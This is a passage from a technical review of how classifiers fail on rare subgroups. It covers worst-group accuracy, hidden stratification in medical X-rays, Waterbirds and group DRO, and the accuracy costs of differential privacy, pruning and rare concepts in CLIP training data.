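Some users of a classifier need to know how accurate it is on one part of the data, such as patients with a particular kind of fracture. Researchers measure this on annotated groups, defined by labels such as age, diagnosis or background. These groups are usually much larger than Feldman's singletons, with dozens or thousands of training examples. Even so, a network that fits all of those examples can misclassify many of the group's unseen members.

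### Average and worst-group accuracy

If group g has frequency w_g and the classifier's accuracy on it is acc_g, then:

average accuracy = w_1 acc_1 + w_2 acc_2 + … + w_m acc_m

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of acc_1, acc_2, …, acc_m

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of every group right, and one group makes up 1% of the data. If it got that whole group wrong instead, its average accuracy would fall to 0.99 × 95%, or about 94%. With 2,000 test images, the margin of error is also about one point, so the drop might go unnoticed.

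Worst-group accuracy would fall from 95% to 0, but it is harder to measure because those 2,000 test images include only about 20 from the rare group. If the classifier gets ten of them right, its true accuracy on the group could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Taking the minimum of several noisy group estimates also tends to underestimate worst-group accuracy. A test set for measuring it needs extra examples from the rare groups.

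### Subclasses that nobody labelled

Measuring accuracy by group requires knowing what the groups are. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a class that affect a model's performance. "Lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

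They first studied the effect on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader ones, and trained a network only on the broad labels. The network was more than 30 points less accurate on some of the narrow classes than on the broad classes that contain them. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

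Similarly, a network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of those the network missed (about seven of twelve).

Rarity is only one cause of such failures. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a network did best on metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, but the joint disease is subtle, and 40% of its cases had originally been labelled "normal".

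The most worrying example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the mistakes of a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

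The measure here is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one, and 0.87 overall. (If all three comparisons used the same disease-free images, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, so they probably used somewhat different sets.)

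A patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. If a hospital used the network to find new cases, hardly any of those patients would have a drain, so the AUC of 0.77 would be a better estimate of its performance than 0.87.

### Waterbirds

The chest drain is a misleading feature, because it goes with the label in the common group and is absent in the rare one. Researchers usually call this a spurious correlation. To study it under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives these shares of the 4,795 training images:

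| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 73% | 4% |
| Waterbirds | 1% | 22% |

The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every image in the two rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this dataset until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. The network's average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. If that group was the smallest one, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point.

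They found the same pattern on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy 41.1%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, which makes them a misleading feature. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy 65.7%.

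### Fitting the exceptions without learning from them

A network that classifies Waterbirds images by background alone gets only about 240 training images wrong. A large network can fit each of these using details peculiar to that image, such as the shape of a branch. A new image of a waterbird on land doesn't have those details, so the network labels it by its background. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites a related suggestion that large networks depend on misleading features because training favours solutions that memorise little.

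In Feldman's model, if the models from every training run label the 56 images correctly but label only 60% of new waterbirds on land correctly, the group's coupling can be at most 0.6, unless the group consists of several subpopulations.

The training method matters too, since the same 56 images can support much better predictions. Sagawa and colleagues applied weight decay at 10,000 times the usual strength, which stopped the network from fitting all the training data. With an otherwise ordinary training method, worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell by less than two points. This agrees with Feldman's theory, in which a learner that can't fit everything loses accuracy on rare examples. But when they combined the same weight decay with an objective that prioritises the worst group, worst-group test accuracy rose to 84.6%. The network then had to fit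 the rare group with little capacity for memorising individual images, so it probably used features that new members of the group share.

### Weights and worst-group training

The simplest remedy is to make rare groups count for more during training. Resampling does this by showing the network rare groups more often or common groups less often, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes it as a simple and effective baseline. Weighting each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group has the same effect on average. In Waterbirds, this weighting makes each image of a waterbird on land count 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. Discarding images until the groups are equal in size would leave only 224 of the 4,795.

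Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss on whichever group is doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

minimise over models: the largest, over groups g, of the average loss on group g

The algorithm gives every group a weight. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, then updates the network using the new weights. This adds less than 5% to the training time. But if the network can fit every training example, all the group losses approach zero and the objective has little left to act on. Without strong regularisation, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%, exactly where ordinary training had it. (On Waterbirds it did help, raising it from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly.)

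Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant chosen by validation. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

The table shows their results after tuning each method. The first number is average accuracy and the second is worst-group accuracy.

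| | Ordinary training | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Resampling provides most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, apparently because its fixed weights overweighted the rare group. Both methods lower average accuracy by one to four points, and both require a group label for every training example.

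### Logit adjustment for rare classes

If the rare groups are whole classes, the class labels are enough. A network's logits are the scores that it converts into probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class is proportional to its frequency, so subtracting the logarithm of the frequency removes this factor:

adjusted score of class y = f_y(x) − log P(y)

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and the network gives one patient a 10% probability of having it, or odds of 1 to 9. Removing the class frequencies multiplies these odds by 99, which makes them 11 to 1, so the adjusted classifier predicts the disease. Accuracy on the rare class goes up, but the patient's chance of having the disease is still 10%. Among patients like this one, the classifier will raise nine false alarms for every correct diagnosis.

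*Change is Hard* uses 12 datasets to compare 20 training methods. One of them, balanced softmax, makes this correction during training. Without any group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 69.6% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 73.8% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Average worst-group accuracy across all the datasets rose from 59.9% to 64.4%. The correction can't help on MultiNLI, because the classes there are already balanced and each gets the same correction. It also can't correct for backgrounds in Waterbirds, because it changes only the class factor in the formula of Tang and colleagues.

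### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. If its representation contains both the bird and the background, the mistakes may come from how its last layer weighs them. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. *A²* (2026) includes a table of published results in which DFR reaches 92.9% worst-group accuracy and 94.2% average accuracy on Waterbirds. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out images and takes far less computation than retraining the whole network.

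Researchers then found that retraining the last layer on held-out images could help even when those images had the same imbalance as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first considers whether training squeezes the training images of each class together in the representation but leaves held-out images spread out, so that a new last layer can find a better boundary. This squeezing did not appear in ordinary training on four benchmarks. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but it gave large improvements when the groups were more balanced. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from group balance.

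This also explains a variant called automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, which does not balance the groups explicitly. It gives each held-out example a weight that depends on p, the probability the original network assigned to the correct label:

weight ∝ exp(−γ p) / (number of held-out examples in the same class)

With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of an image from the same class with p = 0.95. In Waterbirds, the images with low p mostly have the unusual background, so AFR approximately balances the groups without using group labels.

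A new last layer can't use information that the network never learned. In *Change is Hard*, balancing the training of the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with misleading features and by 11.9 points on datasets with unequal classes. On datasets where some attributes were rare, it made no difference, while balancing the training of the earlier layers raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. Neither method helped with attributes that were absent from training. These results fit Feldman and Zhang's finding that most memorisation happens before the last layer, since the earlier layers have to learn any separate representation that a rare kind of image needs.

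### When nobody knows the groups

Without group labels, researchers can look for groups in the network's own representation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the test images of each class into two to five clusters, then picked out clusters with very different error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so a radiologist comparing the clusters would probably have spotted the problem. On the bone and joint X-rays, the method failed to separate out the images with metal implants or those with joint disease. It also ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer, so it would miss the rarest groups.

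Clustering works only if the representation distinguishes the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to discard information irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in how a scanner produced the image. But those differences may cause errors. Hospital records are not a reliable substitute for clustering because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have.

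Other methods look for groups indirectly, through the network's mistakes. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network once, then trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. This also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples, the confusion that Li and colleagues warn about.

JTT also shows how much group labels can matter outside training. Its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. When no group labels are available, *Change is Hard* reports 71.2% for JTT and 69.1% for ordinary training. A likely reason is that JTT needs group labels to choose its settings, as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) points out. Newer methods often have the same requirement. *ProME* (2026) trains without group labels but still assumes that the validation set has them. *Discovering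 Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all. Comparisons that ignore these differences can make a method look more useful than it is in practice.

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. On six datasets in *Change is Hard*, stopping training when overall validation accuracy was highest left worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best available stopping point. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest reduced the gap to 1.8 points and required only class labels. This should work less well if the failing group is a small part of its class, because the class average then hides the group's errors.

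Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data does not avoid the problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that methods for doing this fail on datasets with a strong misleading feature, though they work much better on subpopulations without one.

### Which gains have held up

In large comparisons, balancing groups or classes still helps, but only for some problems. *Change is Hard* finds that, without group labels, there is consistent improvement when features are misleading or classes are unequal, little when attributes are rare, and none when attributes are missing from training. Two methods that retrain the last layer, one of them DFR, had the best average worst-group accuracy, at about 66%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training.

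Some of these gains come with lower precision, the share of a classifier's predictions of a class that are correct. In *Change is Hard*, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. A hospital that switched to such a model might miss fewer rare cases but get more false alarms.

A good result on Waterbirds is also weak evidence about other data. Bell and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with the ranking on CelebA and was negatively correlated with the ranking on NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. This disagreement depends on the setting, however. In the results of *Change is Hard* without group labels, DFR scores highest on both Waterbirds and NICO++, though its lead on NICO++ is only 2.4 points, less than the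 variation between runs.

Training sets with the same group sizes can also differ in usefulness, depending on which images represent each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects small training sets from Waterbirds, varying the difficulty of the images while keeping the number from each group fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 52.2% with difficult images and 64.0% with easy ones. Carlini and colleagues had likewise found that typical images are more useful in small training sets.

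The make-up of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods after altering the smallest group, for example by changing the mix of species among the rare Waterbirds images. On CelebA, a method that had done well on the original test lost about 34.7%. We should expect such drops if an annotated group contains several subpopulations, because a method can do well on the group by learning only the more common ones.

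### Larger models and more pretraining

Most classifiers in these studies start from a network pretrained on a large general dataset. *Change is Hard* finds that larger and more varied pretraining sets consistently improve worst-group accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares two sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.1% for the smaller model and 90.8% for the larger one. For text, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3 than with BERT, the older language model that Sagawa and colleagues used.

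In *A²*, an image model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 94.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels, compared with 78.7% for a version with 21 million. The larger model slightly outperformed DFR, which reached 92.9% using a standard network and group labels. But the images in this test were cropped to the centre, where the birds usually are, which removes part of the misleading background. With random crops, the smaller model reached 32.4%.

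Larger models can also have lower worst-group accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports results for CLIP with no extra training, where the model chooses between descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird on land". With the larger model, worst-group accuracy fell from 46.4% to 25.4% on Waterbirds but rose from 53.4% to 66.9% on CelebA. The larger model may have learned more about birds without matching these descriptions to the right part of the picture.

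Models that answer questions about images have similar problems. *SpurLens* (2025) found significant gaps between groups on Waterbirds in every such model it tested. But it warns that the pasted pictures look artificial, which could cause errors on its own, and that these models never trained on the dataset's misleading backgrounds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) uses a broader set of questions that contain misleading features, and the best model it tested answered only 37.9% correctly. Those models are more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate current ones are.

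## Why privacy protection and compression cost rare groups most

Developers often limit what a network can memorise, either deliberately, to protect the people whose records are in the training data, or as a side effect of shrinking the network to fit on a phone. If Feldman's model is right, both practices should reduce accuracy most on rare subpopulations, where the network may have only one memorised example to rely on.

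### A cap on the memorisation score

Feldman calls a learner γ-memorisation-limited if no example in any training set has a memorisation score above γ. For such a learner, the definition of the score gives:

error on a singleton ≥ error on it when left out − γ

With ten equally likely labels and no clues from other examples, a learner that hasn't seen an example mislabels it 90% of the time. If γ is 0.5, the learner still mislabels the example at least 40% of the time after training on it. Each mislabelled singleton adds τ_1, the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation, to the generalisation error.

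The cap is the same for every example, but some groups contain more singletons worth learning. Feldman calculates the effect for Zipf frequencies, ten labels and γ = 0.5:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combines the groups in the top two rows, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one. The bottom row shows that a group can also lose more because it is varied, even if it is not small.

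The added error levels off in very small groups. With 5,000 subpopulations and 1,000 examples, the same formulas give a lowest possible error of about 32%, and the cap adds only 4.3 percentage points. Most of the errors in such a group come from subpopulations that never appeared in training, and memorisation can't help with those.

### How differential privacy limits memorisation

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the trained model. Let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in one example. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Z of possible models:

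Pr[ A(S) is in Z ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ A(S′) is in Z ] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives 1 to 10 as the typical range for ε. The number δ is a small allowance for failure of the privacy guarantee, usually less than one divided by the number of training examples.

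Differential privacy caps memorisation. If a model trained without a particular example labels it correctly with probability p, a model trained with it does so with probability at most e^ε p + δ. The memorisation score is the difference between these two probabilities. With ten equally likely labels, p is 0.1. At ε = 1 the limit is about 27%, so the score can't exceed 0.17. At ε = 1.8 the limit is 60%, which gives the γ of 0.5 in Feldman's table. The limit applies equally to a patient's record, a picture planted by an attacker and the only training picture of a kiwi on snow.

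At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so this inequality rules out almost nothing. But private training usually adds Gaussian noise, which protects examples better than the inequality alone implies. Berrada and colleagues calculate that at ε = 8, an attacker choosing among 18 equally likely candidates can identify the real training example at most half the time. By similar reasoning, a network should fit an unpredictable label with 18 equally likely values at most about half the time. Singletons therefore stay partly unfitted even under a lenient privacy budget.

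Privacy protection weakens quickly as the number of examples considered together grows, because the privacy budget for ℓ examples is ℓε. At ε = 1 with ten labels, the limit on accuracy rises from 27% for a subpopulation with one example to 74% for a subpopulation with two. With three examples, the limit has almost no effect.

*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) applies a similar model to the gap in error between groups. The data contain a few common subpopulations and a very large number of rare ones. The paper considers private learners with ε below 1.11 that make no mistakes on any subpopulation seen more than once. For some distributions, such a learner has an overall error below 2.5%, but its error on the rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher.

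This theorem does not isolate the effect of privacy, because a learner without privacy protection can have the same gap if the rare subpopulations are so numerous that most never appear in training. Sanyal and colleagues also prove a more informative lower bound on the gap, which depends on the privacy budget. They find that the gap can close under very strict privacy, but only because the learner becomes inaccurate for everyone.

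### Clipping and noise

The standard method for training networks privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example in a random batch, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that example. It then updates the parameters using the average gradient. DP-SGD also clips the gradients, shortening any whose length exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise to their sum.

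Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested gradient clipping and added noise, separately and together, on MNIST after cutting the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500. Without clipping or noise, a network classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. Either one alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. Both together, at ε = 6.23, lowered accuracy to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

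A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The network kept making mistakes on them, so their gradients were long. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for 8s reached a length of 170 and was still 110 at the end of training, while for the common digits it fell from 23 to 11. Clipping shortened all these gradients to a length of 1. The 8s therefore lost the extra influence that their larger errors would have given them, and the noise made it harder for the network to learn from their clipped gradients.

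A rough calculation shows how large a subpopulation must be to stand out from the noise. Suppose it has m training examples whose gradients all point in the same direction. Compare their combined effect over the whole of training with the standard deviation of the accumulated noise in that direction:

effect of the examples / noise ≤ m × B√T / (σN)

B is the batch size, T the number of training steps, σ the size of the noise relative to the clipping limit, and N the size of the training set. For the MNIST experiment, the right-hand side is about 0.7 for a singleton and 330 for the 500 images of 8s. The noise can therefore mask the effect of a singleton, but it would barely affect 500 examples whose gradients all pointed in the same direction.

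Berrada and colleagues approximate ε as B√T/(σN), so the ratio grows with m × ε. For a given ε, it therefore depends on the number of examples in the subpopulation rather than the subpopulation's share of the dataset. The large loss on 8s probably comes more from clipping and slow training, or from the variety among the 8s, than from a limit that privacy imposes on any group of 500 examples.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found unequal losses on more realistic data, though some of these tests have complications. They trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces. Private training lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces, but those photographs came from a different dataset, so skin colour was not the only difference. In a test on tweets, with ε at 3.87 and 8.99, accuracy fell more on African-American English,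 which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets. However, to speed up training, the researchers had given 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect.

On iNaturalist, with eight broad classes and ε = 4.67, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did much worse on small ones. However, both networks classified reptiles well even though they were relatively rare in the training set, so class size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a class loses.

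### Does better tuning remove the gap?

De Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the unequal losses arise mainly because researchers reuse training settings chosen for ordinary networks. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues later tested this on six datasets at ε = 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). With reused settings, private training widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the datasets. Choosing settings specifically for private training improved overall accuracy on all six, but it eliminated the extra gap on only one of those four, which was a dataset for predicting re-arrest.

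Whether private training widens the gap also depends on the measure. On a dataset for predicting employment, it widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy. Demelius and colleagues also tested a variant of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of clipping only the long ones. It seldom did harm, and it narrowed the accuracy gap on some datasets, but not reliably.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse DP-SGD mathematically for a small two-layer network. Each of their images has one part that is the same throughout its class and another that varies. They derive a lower bound on how strongly the network memorises the varying part. Clipping shrinks this bound and noise subtracts from it. This matches the MNIST experiment, but a smaller lower bound does not by itself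 prove that the network memorises less. They call an example "long-tailed" if its varying part is unusually strong, whatever the size of its subpopulation, so the result is about atypical examples more than rare groups.

### Private language models

Private training also makes language models worse at learning new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 were about AI, on subjects mostly too recent to be in its original training data. The researchers had the model write articles on these subjects and used a second model to check each claim against the real article. The original GPT-J got 32.9% of its claims right. Ordinary training raised this to 37.7%. Private training gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6%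 at the stricter budget of ε = 8, where the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these subjects.

In experiments that varied how often a fact appeared, privately trained models learned a fact only if it recurred several times. Under stricter privacy budgets, they failed to learn it even at the highest frequencies tested. This fits the calculation for DP-SGD, in which a stricter budget requires more examples. The models made false claims about what they had failed to learn rather than leaving it out.

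Ramesh and colleagues found a larger effect in a 1-billion-parameter model trained privately from the start, which *VaultGemma* (2025) describes. At ε = 2, this model was less accurate than Google's ordinary Gemma models. The comparison is inexact because the Gemma model trained on the same data was twice as large, and the one of the same size was trained on different data.

### Pruning and quantisation

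Compression reduces the memory and computation a network needs. Pruning removes some of its parameters, typically those closest to zero, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Feldman expects compression to limit memorisation, since fitting an unpredictable label usually takes extra capacity. This argument is informal, because compression provides no guarantee like that of differential privacy.

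In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that heavily compressed networks have similar average accuracy to the originals but behave very differently on a small subset of images. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) examined which groups this affects. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and removed between 30% and 99% of the parameters, with 30 networks at each level. Average accuracy was 94.7% without pruning, 94.8% with half of the parameters removed, 94.1% with 90% removed, and 91.0% with 99% removed. Quantising the networks to 8 bits barely changed average accuracy.

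Hooker and colleagues counted an image as affected by compression if its most common prediction differed between the compressed and uncompressed networks. There were 555 such images at 30% pruning, 3,229 at 90%, and about 400 with quantisation. Rare attributes were over-represented among them, as the long-tail account predicts. The networks got only about half of these images right, partly because of how the researchers selected them. With just two labels, a changed prediction means that either the uncompressed networks or the compressed ones were mostly wrong.

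The results by group are less clear than the paper suggests. In its main example, removing 95% of the parameters raised the false-positive rate by 49.5% for men but only 6.3% for women. These are relative changes, which the table converts into error rates.

| Group and mistake | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men, classified as not blond | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women, classified as not blond | 19.1% | 26.8% |
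| Other men, classified as blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Other women, classified as blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |

The 49.5% increase is for men who aren't blond, a common group that the networks still classify almost perfectly. Pruning raised the error rate for blond men, the rare group, by about 5 points, which is far more than the average increase but less than the nearly 8 points for blond women, who are far more common.

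Other results suggest that the harm depends on the pruning method. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their parameters without becoming more biased, if developers select the parameters to remove from the whole network at once and then train it further. This does not show that pruning benefits rare groups. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that quantisation affects individual classes much less than pruning does. The CelebA networks are tiny by current standards, so these experiments are weak evidence about the effects of compressing large language models.

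### When private training is not unequal

The best counter-evidence on privacy comes from networks pretrained on public data. Berrada and colleagues pretrained an image network on 14 million public images, then used DP-SGD to train it on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They used much larger batches than usual and carefully tuned the amount of noise. On CheXpert, the AUC was 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 90.0% without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, they found that private training did not systematically widen the gaps between patient groups defined by age, sex and race.

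Pretraining helps because the network already has useful features and can learn about a new group from less information. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reports 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.5, also with pretraining. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise at each step. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already found that larger batches narrow the gap on MNIST, though they also weaken privacy if the other settings stay the same. Berrada and colleagues report similar results for smaller networks without pretraining, which is harder to reconcile with the gaps that Demelius and colleagues found.

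These results are consistent with Feldman's theorem because the patient groups are much larger than singletons. Berrada and colleagues warn that a group may need a minimum size before private training works as well for it as ordinary training does. In the mixture model, private training must reduce accuracy on subpopulations with only a few examples if nothing else reveals their labels. For groups with hundreds or thousands of examples, the drop in accuracy depends largely on the training method, and better methods can remove much of it.

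Public pretraining avoids the limit by supplying the missing information from public data. But *VaultGemma* points out that private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data, so a network may still reveal what it memorised during pretraining. Public pretraining also can't help with a rare disease that appears in no public dataset.

The usual remedies for rare groups are hard to combine with DP-SGD. If each image of a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a common image, the trained model can reveal more about it, and the standard privacy calculation no longer holds. Feldman suggests giving rare groups a larger privacy budget if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk. People in those groups would then have less protection than everyone else, and research that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite found that privacy attacks already affect underrepresented groups disproportionately.

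## Rare concepts and rarely stated facts in large pretrained models

Developers train large models on web text or captioned images, then use them for tasks nobody had in mind when collecting the data. These data have no class labels to count, so researchers have searched them for individual concepts and facts, and compared how often each appears with how well a model handles it. Models do badly on both rare visual concepts and rarely stated facts, for partly different reasons. Five photographs of a night snake give a model some evidence about what other night snakes look like, but a model can't infer one person's birthday from five other people's.

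### Counting concepts in captioned images

CLIP and similar models can classify images without further training on the classes, as in the Waterbirds tests, by matching each image to a description. This is usually called zero-shot classification, which can wrongly imply that the model has never seen the classes, since its training data may contain thousands of pictures of them.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appear in five training sets, the largest with about 400 million image–caption pairs. For the captions, they reduced each noun to its dictionary form and indexed the captions that contain it. For the images, they ran a tagging model that marks which of the concepts a picture shows. Their final count for a concept includes only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture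 match it.

Captions often do not describe their pictures. In YFCC-15M, a set of photographs from Flickr, 36% of the pairs had no concept that appeared in both the caption and the picture, compared with 5% in LAION-400M, the largest set. Counting concepts is difficult even when both the caption and the picture are checked. The index matches a two-word concept whenever both words occur, so "a snake on the road at night" would count as a caption about a night snake. This error is caught only if the tagging model finds no night snake in the picture, and the model may be poor at recognising rare snakes.

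Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted only captions but checked their meaning more carefully. They asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept and found the LAION captions that contained any of them. They then used a second language model to check whether each caption used the name in the intended sense, which keeps tiger sharks and Tiger Woods out of the count for "tiger". They adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the retrieved captions in a small hand-checked sample were correct.

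Both groups found long tails. More than two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were almost absent relative to the size of the datasets. The counts in different datasets were also strongly correlated (0.63 to 0.97), so another collection from the web would probably have few examples of the same concepts. Deliberate balancing helps only by limiting the common concepts. MetaCLIP, a later model of the same type, was trained on data collected by searching for 500,000 phrases and keeping at most 20,000 images for each. Parashar and colleagues point out that more than half of the phrases still had fewer than 50 images.

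### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

They found the same pattern when models matched images with captions, and in quality scores for generated images. Some of the lines dip slightly at the most common concepts. Each plotted point averages over the concepts in a frequency range, so the lines do not show how far individual concepts depart from the trend.

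Parashar and colleagues report that CLIP's overall accuracy on ImageNet is 60–80%, but below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. Models trained on LAION were more accurate on classes that appeared more often in LAION's captions. CLIP and MetaCLIP were also more accurate on those classes, probably because their training data, which are private, also come from the web.

If b is 10, accuracy rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in frequency. One more point then takes 26% more examples, because 10^(1/10) is about 1.26. That is 26 more pictures for a concept with 100, and 260,000 more for a concept with a million. Twenty points take a hundred times as many examples, which is what "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to. By the same formula, an extra picture of the rarer concept raises accuracy about 10,000 times as much as an extra picture of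 the common one. A larger web crawl would therefore add mostly pictures of common concepts, which improve accuracy least.

All of this assumes that adding pictures of a concept has the same effect as moving from a rare concept to a common one. But rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. For example, a night snake looks like several other snakes, while few things look like a fire engine.

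Udandarao and colleagues tested whether common concepts do well because the training set contains near-copies of their test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of frequency. They also found the trend in models trained on 30 million synthetic image–caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. This result is better evidence against the idea that rare concepts are simply harder, because in that case changing the frequencies should have weakened the trend. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the synthetic mix differed from the web's. A more direct test would be to train two models on data that differ only in the number of night snakes.

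### Rare names and rare things

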